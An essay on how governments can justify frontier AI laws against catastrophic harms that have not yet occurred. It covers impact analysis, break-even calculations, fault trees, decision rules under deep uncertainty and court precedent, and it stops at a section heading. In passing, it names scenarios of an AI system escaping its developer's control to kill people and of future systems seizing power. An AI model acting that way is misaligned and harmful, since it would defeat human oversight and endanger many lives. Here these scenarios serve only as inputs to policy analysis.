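# Justifying laws against catastrophic AI harms that have never yet occurred

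## What does a normal justification for regulation require, and why does an unprecedented harm break it?

Frontier AI laws place duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The duties include publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents and, in some bills, submitting to outside tests or orders to halt a model. The laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large losses from one event. Several US laws and bills set the threshold near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. No frontier model has yet caused mass casualties, and nobody has shown that one was the decisive cause of a loss on that scale.

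Governments usually defend a rule by measuring harm that has already happened and estimating how much of that harm the rule will prevent in future. The formal version is a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates a rule's costs and benefits compared with what would happen without it. When a harm is unprecedented in kind or scale, analysts have no past cases to count, and most of the later steps in the analysis depend on that count.

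### An ordinary impact analysis, step by step

*Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US agency rules, lays out the steps for analyzing a rule. An agency describes the need for the rule, defines the baseline, sets a time horizon, identifies alternatives and works out their consequences, and only then puts numbers and dollar values on those consequences. The US rear-visibility rule of 2014 shows how this works when the data are good. It requires new cars and light trucks to show the driver a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle, which in practice means a rear camera.

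The need for the rule was easy to document. Reversing vehicles killed 267 people and injured about 15,000 in an average year, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014). Children under five accounted for 31 percent of the deaths.

The baseline is what is expected to happen without the rule. NHTSA projected that 73 percent of new vehicles would have cameras by 2018 anyway, and this projection affected the result more than anything else. Cameras across the whole fleet would save 58 to 69 lives a year by about 2054, but NHTSA could credit the rule with only 13 to 15 of those lives, plus 1,125 to 1,332 avoided injuries. The agency also could not tell how many manufacturers were installing cameras in anticipation of the rule, so it repeated the analysis with a baseline of 59 percent. Both costs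 and benefits rose, and costs still exceeded benefits.

NHTSA tested warning sensors and extra mirrors as cheaper alternatives to cameras. Drivers with sensors alone generally ignored the warning, or paused and then kept reversing. Mirrors gave a small, distorted picture. NHTSA estimated that cameras prevented 28 to 33 percent of the crashes in question, and it could make that estimate because it had tested drivers by placing an unexpected object behind their vehicles. To estimate costs, its engineers took camera systems apart and priced each part. A full system cost $132 to $142 per vehicle, or $43 to $45 if the vehicle already had a screen, for a yearly total of $546 to $620 million.

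The benefit of such a rule is the harm it avoids, calculated by multiplying the yearly toll by the share of it that the rule reaches, the rule's effectiveness, and a dollar value for each death or injury. For deaths, that dollar value is called the value of a statistical life. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $9 million to remove a risk that would be expected to kill one of them. Sunstein (2014) points out in *The Limits of Quantification* that this puts a price on small risks, not on anyone's life. The figure is less certain than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, and a car worker, for example,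 may have little idea how dangerous the job is. Agencies have raised the value they use since 2014.

An analyst must also discount, that is, reduce the value of benefits that arrive later. A benefit *B* that comes *t* years from now has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. US agencies commonly report results at both 3 and 7 percent. At 3 percent, $1 million in 40 years is worth about $307,000 today; at 7 percent it is worth about $67,000. Car buyers pay for a camera on the day of purchase and gain from it over the vehicle's life, so the rate changed only the benefits in NHTSA's primary estimate. These were $344 million a year at 3 percent and $265 million at 7 percent, against costs of $546 million. Discounting matters a great deal for harms that are generations away, but much less for a harm that people fear will occur within five years, which keeps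 about 70 percent of its value even at the higher rate.

The net benefit was therefore negative, by $202 million to $281 million a year in the primary estimate. Each life saved (counting injuries as fractions of a life) would cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million, well above the $9 million that Sunstein gives as the standard value of a life at the time.

NHTSA adopted the rule anyway. Congress had ordered it to expand the driver's view in the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, and the agency concluded that cameras were the least costly way to comply. It also pointed to benefits it could not price, above all the anguish of parents and caretakers who run over their own child. The statute was probably the main reason for the decision, since it required NHTSA to issue a rule. Sunstein is more interested in the unpriced benefits, and asks how large they would have to be to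 cover the gap. This is break-even analysis, which works out what a rule must achieve to be worth its cost.

### Which inputs go missing

The calculation for this rule had a number in every row, even though the result did not support the rule, but the same calculation for a rule against catastrophic AI harm has numbers in few rows.

| Input | Rear-visibility rule | Rule against catastrophic AI harm |
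|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm without the rule | 267 deaths and about 15,000 injuries | No events to count |
| Baseline | 73% of new vehicles with cameras by 2018 | A guess about voluntary safety work on models that do not exist yet |
| Effectiveness | 28–33%, from driver tests | No catastrophe to test against, only stand-ins such as planted faults |
| Value of avoided harm | Lives and injuries at standard values | A standard value per death, but an unknown number of deaths |
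| Cost | $43–$142 per vehicle | Staff, testing and delay, which firms can estimate |

When a harm has never occurred, analysts can still measure the costs of regulating it, but mostly not the benefits. An analyst who reports only what is measurable will therefore list a cost and no benefit, and readers tend to assume the benefit is zero. Phillips-Robins argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that policymakers commonly ignore such risks. As of 2022, no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to value regulating hostile or misaligned AI, or preventing pandemics or bioterrorist attacks.

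A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 26 percent, the chance of going ten years without one would still be about one in twenty. For AI, the evidence is weaker still, because models change so much over ten years that those years hardly count as repeated trials.

People have long disputed whether anyone can put a probability on such an event. John Maynard Keynes held that there is no basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war. Decision theorists now call this deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can estimate the probabilities with reasonable confidence. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the idea to catastrophes generally, and think we can discuss them only through stories.

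Phillips-Robins rejects this, borrowing Milton Friedman's reply that people act as if they had assigned probabilities, because they have to act. Commuters who take the New York subway have in effect judged the chance of an attack that day to be negligible, whatever they say about it. Officials who choose among policies are in the same position. A decision does seem to imply some range of probabilities, but the implied number may be a poor estimate, and an opponent has no way to check it. Phillips-Robins partly concedes this, and wants agencies to include a rigorous written justification with the figures whenever a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

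### Three meanings of "it has never happened"

How much an analyst can recover depends on what has happened instead.

Some possible harms have no precedent, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and killing large numbers of people on its own initiative. The available evidence consists of experiments on models, theoretical argument and expert forecasts, so every factor in calculating a law's benefits rests on judgment.

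In other cases an analogue has occurred, meaning the same harm from a different cause. If someone used a model to help make and release a pathogen, the result would be an epidemic, and there are records of past epidemics. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that Covid-19 killed 22 million people. An analogue can provide evidence of how severe the harm would be and sometimes a rough rate of attempts, but not of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. This is a serious gap because a rule on AI models can reduce only the marginal risk.

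Precursor events are incidents below the catastrophic level that show part of the path to catastrophe is real. Suppose an attacker follows a model's instructions and produces a toxin too weak to kill anyone. The analyst can then split the probability in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe, given a precursor)

With enough incidents, the first factor can be counted, but the second remains a matter of judgment. Fifty failed attempts may mean that attackers are getting close or that some later step reliably stops them, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

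A frontier AI bill will often cover harms from all three groups, so the evidence has to be weighed separately for each harm. A general complaint that the bill's dangers are "speculative" is too coarse. A harm can also move from one group to another as incidents accumulate, provided someone records them. This is one argument for evidence-generating duties, which are legal duties, such as incident reporting or outside testing, that mainly produce information.

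### Who has to do the analysis

Since the early 1980s, the White House has required US executive agencies to conduct a formal impact analysis for most economically significant rules (Leiserson 2026, *Reforming regulation*). The current requirement comes from Executive Order 12866 of 1993. According to OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers any rule likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or to materially harm such things as a sector, jobs, the environment or public safety.

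OMB's detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and first revised in 2023, with a draft in April and a final text in November (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In early 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the old one (Executive Order 14192, Federal Register 2025). OMB did so on February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda showed no later change to the circular as of summer 2026. OMB's director also restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94, a companion document on discount rates that is the source of the 7 percent rate (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

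An agency that writes a frontier AI rule today therefore works from guidance dated September 2003. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed amending that guidance to discuss catastrophic risks explicitly. OMB knew in 2003 that some risks fitted its method poorly. In its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits*, it asked for public comments on its general guidelines and, separately, on how to analyze and manage emerging risks.

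Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to name at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and it has the White House set a yearly limit on the total cost of new rules. The limit counts only costs, so even a well-supported estimate of catastrophes avoided would not help a rule fit under it. The order exempts regulations related to national security or homeland security functions, which might include some AI rules.

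Critics have also argued that formal analysis suits other kinds of rule poorly. Leiserson wants to exempt tax and benefit rules from it, because the standard method counts money moving from one party to another as no net gain or loss and so leaves out the purpose of the rule. The method ignores a tax rule's known effect, whereas it would include the effect of a rule against an unprecedented harm if anyone could measure it. Both problems produce a similarly lopsided table that opponents can quote and perhaps use in court.

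Congress and the state legislatures are under no such order. They generally rely on findings (statements of fact written into the bill), testimony at hearings, and fiscal notes, which estimate what a bill will cost the government's budget but don't count deaths avoided. A legislature can therefore legally pass a frontier AI statute without a benefit estimate, but if it leaves the details to an executive agency, the agency must then produce the analysis. In the case of the camera rule, Congress ordered a wider view behind vehicles in an Act that became law in February 2008, and NHTSA published its final figures about six years later. Phillips-Robins reports that about a third of agency regulations begin with an explicit requirement from Congress.

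### The standard for enacting and the standard for intervening

An evidentiary standard is how much proof, and of what kind, someone needs before acting. Debates about frontier AI laws involve two such standards, which people on both sides often confuse. The standard for enacting is the proof a legislature should have before it passes a law. The standard for intervening is the proof an authority must have before it uses a power under that law, such as halting a model.

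Car safety regulation treats rules for a whole class of products differently from actions against one company. NHTSA based its camera requirement for every manufacturer on national crash data and tests with a sample of drivers. That rule covers many vehicles nobody has designed yet, and manufacturers can anticipate its costs and share them. A recall order affects one company, sometimes overnight, and NHTSA has to find a safety defect in that company's particular vehicles before issuing it.

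With AI too, analogues, precursor events and expert judgment might be enough to justify a law that makes developers report incidents, but far too general to justify shutting down one company's model. It is a mistake to demand proof of imminent disaster before a legislature may pass a reporting law, because that is the standard for intervening, not for legislating. The opposite mistake is to assume that a good case for the law justifies every use of the powers it grants.

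The evidence a law requires for enforcement also limits what the law can prevent. If an authority can halt a model only after proof of actual catastrophic harm, it cannot act against an unprecedented harm until the first catastrophe has happened, however strong the evidence was when the legislature passed the law.

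## How can the benefit of a law be estimated when the harm has never happened?

Break-even analysis, which Sunstein applied to the unpriced benefits of the camera rule, also works when the missing number is a probability, as it usually is with a catastrophe. The analyst takes the cost of the law and the size of the harm as given, and solves for the change in probability:

required reduction in annual probability = annual cost / size of harm

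US agencies use the technique widely, as the Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber notes in *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein. OMB's 2003 guidance, which calls it threshold analysis, recommends it as one aid among several. But Sunstein would use it to settle nearly every case in which an agency cannot fully quantify costs and benefits.

### The numbers for a frontier AI law

Suppose a frontier AI law costs $500 million a year in staff, testing and enforcement. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists the official value of a statistical life as $14.2 million at the Department of Transportation and $14.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services.

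At the higher figure, an event that kills one million people is a loss of $14.2 trillion. The law breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of such an event by about 1 in 28,400. An event that kills 50 people, the threshold in several US bills, is a loss of $710 million. The law would have to lower the yearly probability of an event that size by 70 percentage points to break even, which is possible only if such events would otherwise happen in most years.

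Suppose the law also slows AI development, so that the public loses $10 billion a year in benefits. The yearly cost is then $10.5 billion.

| Deaths in one event | Loss at $14.2 million each | Reduction needed at $500 million a year | Reduction needed with $10 billion of delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $710 million | 70 percentage points | Impossible with one event a year; the law would have to stop about 15 |
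| 1,000 | $14.2 billion | 3.5 percentage points | 74 percentage points |
| 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | 1 in 2,840 | 1 in 135 |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 28,400 | 1 in 1,350 |

The economic case for such a law therefore depends on harms far above the statutory minimum. A threshold of 50 deaths may be a sensible trigger for a legal duty, since developers need to know which risks they must plan for. But a sponsor cannot justify the bill's cost by describing a 50-death event unless such events are frequent or the law costs much less than $500 million.

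Delay also matters far more than compliance in this example, raising the required reduction 21-fold. A duty to publish a safety plan probably delays release very little, while a duty to obtain approval first could delay it a great deal. Two bills with similar compliance costs can therefore have very different break-even points.

The required reduction also combines two separate judgments, because a law can remove only a share of whatever risk exists:

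reduction in probability = baseline probability × share of the risk that the law removes

If the law removes a tenth of the risk, the baseline probability of a million-death event must be at least 1 in 2,840 a year for its benefits to cover its costs, or about 1 in 135 if delay costs are included. An analyst must also decide whose deaths to count. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the million deaths fell evenly across the world and the analyst counted only Americans, the required reduction in annual probability, without delay costs, would rise from 1 in 28,400 to roughly 1 in 1,100.

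Break-even analysis can also distract from better versions of a rule. Farber describes the Justice Department's standards against prison rape, which passed the break-even test so easily that commenters asked for stricter ones. The department refused, on grounds Farber finds dubious, and Farber blames the method because it compares the rule only with having no rule. Running the calculation on each added provision avoids this problem. If outside testing adds $200 million a year to the cost of a reporting law, it needs to lower the probability of a million-death event by a further 1 in 71,000 to break even.

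### An estimate that governments should pay more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package that combines measures against pandemics and nuclear war with funding for AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has happened, so they combine published estimates of the risk into a figure of about 1.85 percent per decade.

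They assume that the package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying then falls by 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the low end of the transportation department's 2021 range. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7 percent a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

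The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the assumed baseline. If the true baseline were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of the risk to break even, which is much harder to believe of any package. The estimate that it would cut the risk by 0.1 points is itself a judgment. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

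Their result offers only loose support for a frontier AI law, because they allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance and most of the money to biodefense. Their most secure argument concerns pandemics on the scale of Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and which they say occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the observed frequency, would be worth $32 billion a year. The same reasoning could support an AI law aimed at AI-assisted biological attacks, but only for the marginal risk that models add.

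### What homeland security rules show about the method

The Department of Homeland Security has long had the same problem, since it cannot count the attacks a rule will stop. Its economists have often reported how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. One such rule required travelers entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or similar document. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a commercial risk model to estimate expected US terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it cut those losses by 7 to 13 percent. If the expected losses were half as large, the required percentage would double.

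The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that security officials neglected probability. Officials focused on worst cases and added probabilities that they should have multiplied. Mueller and Stewart then ran the break-even calculation on the whole increase in domestic security spending after 2001. To be worth the money, the added spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day.

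They object to officials leaving out the likelihood of an attack, and they use break-even reasoning themselves. It works well for them because four such attacks a day is obviously absurd. Nobody has a comparable sense of whether a law would lower the chance of a million deaths from AI by 1 in 28,400. Break-even reasoning settles a case when the required figure is clearly too high or clearly trivial. Otherwise, someone still has to judge whether the law would achieve it.

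Break-even analysis still requires a guess about probability, as critics often complain, but that guess is easier than estimating the benefit directly. If a law breaks even at a 10 percent risk, officials only need to judge whether the risk exceeds 10 percent, not whether it is 15. Two legislators whose estimates of the probability differ tenfold may find that both are above the threshold. Officials still have to make the choice, as *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out about benefits that are hard to quantify, but the calculation shows them how likely the catastrophe must be to justify the law.

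Farber doubts that officials judge even the bounds well. US agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists would fly passenger jets into buildings, or that a deep-water oil well would suffer a massive blowout. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident come to treat the risk as zero, and colleagues who disagree may damage their careers. It is also a mistake to ask only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost, because the most likely level of harm may be well below the break-even point while a small chance remains of a harm far above it.

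The formula also applies to decisions not to act. A legislature that considers a million-death event and rejects a $500 million law against it has in effect judged that the law would lower the event's probability by less than 1 in 28,400, or has not thought about the question. It usually doesn't have to write that judgment down. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that cost-benefit analysis misses the most consequential federal decision about catastrophic risks, the decision not to act, because the White House reviews only the rules that agencies choose to propose.

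### Ways to estimate the probability

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare failure by breaking it into steps for which they have some evidence. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward through the events that could produce it. If several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst calculates the chance that none of them happens and subtracts it from one. Studies of reactor accidents rely on this method.

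A tree for an attack with a pathogen that an AI model helped to make might have four steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance each year that a capable group tries, a 5 percent chance that the model gives it decisive help it could not find elsewhere, a 10 percent chance that it then makes a working pathogen, and a 5 percent chance that the release kills a million people. The chance that all four happen is 1 in 40,000 a year. A $500 million law would fail the break-even test on this harm even if it removed the risk entirely.

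If each of the four estimates is too low by a factor of two, the true product is sixteen times larger, or 1 in 2,500, and the law passes if it removes only 9 percent of the risk. Modest errors at each step can therefore reverse the conclusion. The steps may also depend on one another, since a model good enough to help make a pathogen may be good enough to help release it. An analyst who treats them as independent will then get too low a figure. The tree also contains only the paths that somebody thought of. It is probably most useful to a legislature for showing which step a proposed duty would act on and where opponents should aim their objections.

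Some of those step probabilities will come from experts. In structured expert elicitation, an analyst asks a panel for a range of possible values instead of a single best guess, and often tests the panelists on questions with known answers to give more weight to the better-calibrated ones. Farber prefers this to break-even judgments by an agency's own staff, because a wider pool of experts counters groupthink.

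The method is weaker for an unprecedented harm because the analyst can check experts only on other questions, and skill at those may not carry over. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine learning researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Experts on older dangers also differ widely. One estimate they cite puts the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, a 25-fold range. If a panel on AI were that uncertain and the break-even point fell inside its range, its answers would not settle whether to pass the law.

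The social theorist Jon Elster doubted that such numbers deserve any weight. He wrote that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that officials can improve bad estimates by studying a question at length and revising their answers. This reply is more persuasive for the next few years of AI than for the distant future, because evidence about models arrives quickly enough for forecasters to correct themselves.

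### Writing the disaster first

Fault trees and expert panels need someone to name the disaster in advance. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main obstacle with frontier AI, because nobody has thought of many of the possible harms. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones.

They sort possible events into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. One team writes detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the cycle repeats. Each round should move some events out of the unimagined group. The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance, where total loss over a period is the sum of the losses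 from a random number of events. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often events occur, then:

expected yearly loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

One approach is modeled on terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance program asked insurers to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims from an imaginary car bomb at a named corner in Atlanta. The program specified the time, the wind, 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium.

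The precedent supports only the half of the proposal that asks insurers to estimate severity. Insurers could answer because they knew which buildings and workers they covered, and the exercise asked what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that was. With AI, insurers may also be able to estimate severity, at least for attacks on hospitals, banks or power grids whose insurers know what an outage costs. But underwriters would have no claims from which to estimate frequency, so they would have to rely on judgment, like any other panel of experts.

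A vivid, specific story tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes a story less likely. This may be why Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to stay independent. They also expect the process to restrain pessimism, since each story has to hold up when someone else tries to price it. They concede that the process cannot eliminate the deepest uncertainty.

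### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

For some kinds of event, even a good estimate of the typical loss is a poor guide to the average loss. Human height has thin tails, meaning that extremes are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Stock prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins reports that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2021 was 50.3 percent, while the expected maximum under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, was about 16 percent. Pandemics and wars also have fat tails, and the few worst events cause most of the deaths. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, observe that catastrophes are both fat-tailed and rare, which makes their occurrence and size hard to predict.

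Suppose the chance that an event kills more than *x* people falls in proportion to 1/*x*^*a*. If *a* is 1, events ten times as deadly are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold step in size adds the same number of expected deaths. If *a* is 0.5, events ten times as deadly are about a third as likely, so each step adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the last. The estimate then depends mostly on the largest event the analyst considers, and raising that limit from one million deaths to 100 million makes the expected toll about ten times larger. Nobody knows whether AI harms follow this pattern. If they do, most of the benefit of a law would come from preventing the largest events, which analysts know least about.

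The economist Martin Weitzman developed an extreme version of this argument, the "dismal theorem", in his work on climate change. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and the standard formulas let that value rise without limit as income approaches zero. If, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then pay nearly its whole income to avoid the risk.

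Weitzman was concerned that nobody knows the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly the probability falls as warming becomes more extreme. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90 percent chance of two to five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, which leaves about 5 percent for anything higher. The same central estimate fits both a thin tail, where there is little chance of more than six degrees, and a fat tail, where the chance of more than ten degrees exceeds 1 percent.

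The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck criticized the assumption that losses have no limit. They pointed out that the infinite result depends on the value of a dollar growing without bound as consumption collapses. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that extinction is the worst possible outcome but not an infinitely bad one, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. If the loss has a limit, the expected value is finite and the theorem no longer implies that society should spend everything. But the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and no data can determine where it should be. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on AI safety, though it gives good reason not to trust a single expected-value figure.

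### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

If a possible loss is large enough, even a very small probability of it seems to justify any law. Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of destroying the earth. If extinction is bad enough, regulators should perhaps have banned them on that suggestion alone. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions fanaticism.

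Ordinary cost-benefit analysis puts a finite value on even the worst catastrophe, so a law must reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses a population of 330 million Americans. If an event killed all of them, the loss at $14.2 million each would be about $4.7 quadrillion. A $500 million law would have to lower the yearly probability of that event by about 1 in 9 million, or by 1 in 450,000 if it also delayed $10 billion of benefits. A critic can dispute whether a law achieves even these small reductions, and a reduction of one in a trillion would not be enough.

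The limit disappears if the analyst counts everyone who might live in the future. Livermore notes that extinction would be worse than the sum of the lives lost, because it would also prevent all later lives. Shulman and Thornley see the force of this view but argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on it, because doing so would impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk. They would instead count what present citizens are willing to pay to reduce the risk, which they think already justifies spending much more than governments now do.

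Phillips-Robins shows why it is awkward to ignore any probability below some cutoff, even if doing so might seem simpler. Most people would trade a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. They would then accept another slight drop in probability for another enormous gain, and keep accepting such trades until the chance of success is arbitrarily small. Anyone who rejects the end of the series has to say which step was wrong.

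Phillips-Robins prefers to discount extraordinary claims. A claim that a program will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten, so an analyst should revise prior expectations less in response to it. In some models of this reasoning, a program's expected value falls as its claimed benefit rises.

A law that restricts an AI model might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a cure, because the model could help end a pandemic as well as start one. Both outcomes are very unlikely, and an estimate of the law's benefit has to weigh them against each other. An argument that relies only on vast stakes, with no evidence about which outcome is more likely, supports strict regulation and no regulation equally well.

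### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is appealing when one option could end in mass death and another would only cost money.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, tends to give either an extreme answer or none. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a grave long-term danger. Maximin rules out the drug. With frontier AI, a developer in another country might cause the disaster whatever one legislature does, so the worst case may be the same under a reporting law, a licensing law and no law. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer one of these options over another, even if one of the laws would make the disaster much less likely.

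Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin "a blunt tool" and favors a version that also counts the best case:

score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. Suppose one credible model estimates the harm from inaction at $10 billion and another at $1 billion, and nobody can tell which is right. The harm is scored at $7.3 billion if α is 0.7 and at $5.5 billion if α is 0.5. A rule that costs $6 billion and prevents all of the harm therefore passes at 0.7 but fails at 0.5. Farber regards the simple arithmetic as an advantage because elected officials can see that they are choosing a degree of pessimism. But they must still decide which cases are plausible enough to include, which again requires a rough judgment of probability.

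Another method, developed at RAND and called robust decision making, looks for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign the policy and run the model again. This suits climate policy, where models link emissions to warming. No comparable model links a duty on AI developers to the number of catastrophes, so for now the method can do little for a frontier AI law beyond suggesting that lawmakers look for duties that would be useful under several different accounts of the danger.

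Farber doesn't think any one of these techniques has won, and would instead change what an agency has to disclose. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* contains the full text of the guidance Farber would have OMB give to agencies. When an agency cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome with confidence, it would have to:

- state that it cannot do so
- explain why the outcome matters to the rule
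- summarize the credible scientific evidence
- evaluate the possible impacts using methods that scientists generally accept

The agency would also describe alternative scenarios and explain how it built and assessed them. Low-probability catastrophes would count as "reasonably foreseeable" if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on pure conjecture. Farber adapted the wording from federal rules on environmental impact statements because agencies and courts already knew it.

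This would fix the problem of listing costs without benefits, since the analysis would have to include the catastrophe even without a number. The agency would still have to decide how much weight to give it, and much would depend on where credible evidence ends and conjecture begins. Experiments in which a model helped novices with dangerous laboratory work would presumably count as credible evidence, but a purely theoretical argument that future systems will seize power might not, although some researchers consider that the gravest danger.

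OMB's 2003 guidance is much less demanding. It lets agencies present several scenarios without probabilities, but does not explain how to build them or what to conclude from them. It also advises agencies to consider doing more research before issuing a rule when uncertainty could change the result. That advice may be circular for a frontier AI rule, because developers hold much of the relevant evidence and a government may need a rule to obtain it.

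## What proof do courts demand when a rule guards against a harm nobody has seen?

Judges reviewing a frontier AI law would ask whether the people who made it had enough support for it. They would ask whether the law is worth its cost only if a statute made that the test. The support they require depends on who made the rule, what the governing statute requires and whether the rule burdens something the Constitution protects. A legislature may regulate most business conduct on a plausible guess, but it usually needs evidence to restrict or compel speech. An agency has to give evidence and reasons.

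### Acting before anyone can prove harm

The leading American decision on preventive rules is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a gasoline additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

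The manufacturers barely disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that the body absorbs it from the air, and that cars emitted about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But EPA had little hard proof that exhaust had made anyone ill, because people also take in lead from food, paint and dust, and nobody can tell the sources apart once the lead is in the blood. The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm.

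The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a danger doesn't have to end in injury. The court also refused to set a fixed level of probability. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm can count as much as a large risk of a lesser one. This is close to multiplying probability by severity, as a break-even analysis does, though the judges used no numbers. EPA could draw conclusions from trends, theory and incomplete data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

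Proof was hard to get in *Ethyl* for reasons that also apply to AI. The feared effects of lead would take a lifetime to appear, no unexposed population existed for comparison, and researchers could not ethically poison people. Researchers also cannot test whether a model helps terrorists by letting them release a pathogen. But EPA was dealing with a known poison that doctors could measure in blood. *Ethyl* therefore supports a rule against AI-assisted biological attacks, where the way people would die is well understood, more strongly than a rule against a model that seizes power on its own.

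The decision also bears on marginal risk. Ethyl Corporation argued that EPA had to show exhaust was dangerous "in and of itself". The court compared this to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill that someone swallows. EPA could count lead from cars as part of total lead exposure, provided it significantly increased that total. An AI developer might argue that its model is harmless alone because the other information needed to cause harm is already public. *Ethyl* suggests that this is no defense if the model adds significantly to the danger, although the regulator still has to show that it does.

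The result depended largely on the word "endanger" in the statute, which was later central to *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case on greenhouse gases. Another section of the same Act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, and the court read that phrase as requiring proof of actual harm. The court also gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the statute. Judges would not do that today, because the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to decide for themselves what statutes mean. A legislature that wants an AI agency to act early should therefore say so plainly.

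### A significant risk, shown to be more likely than not

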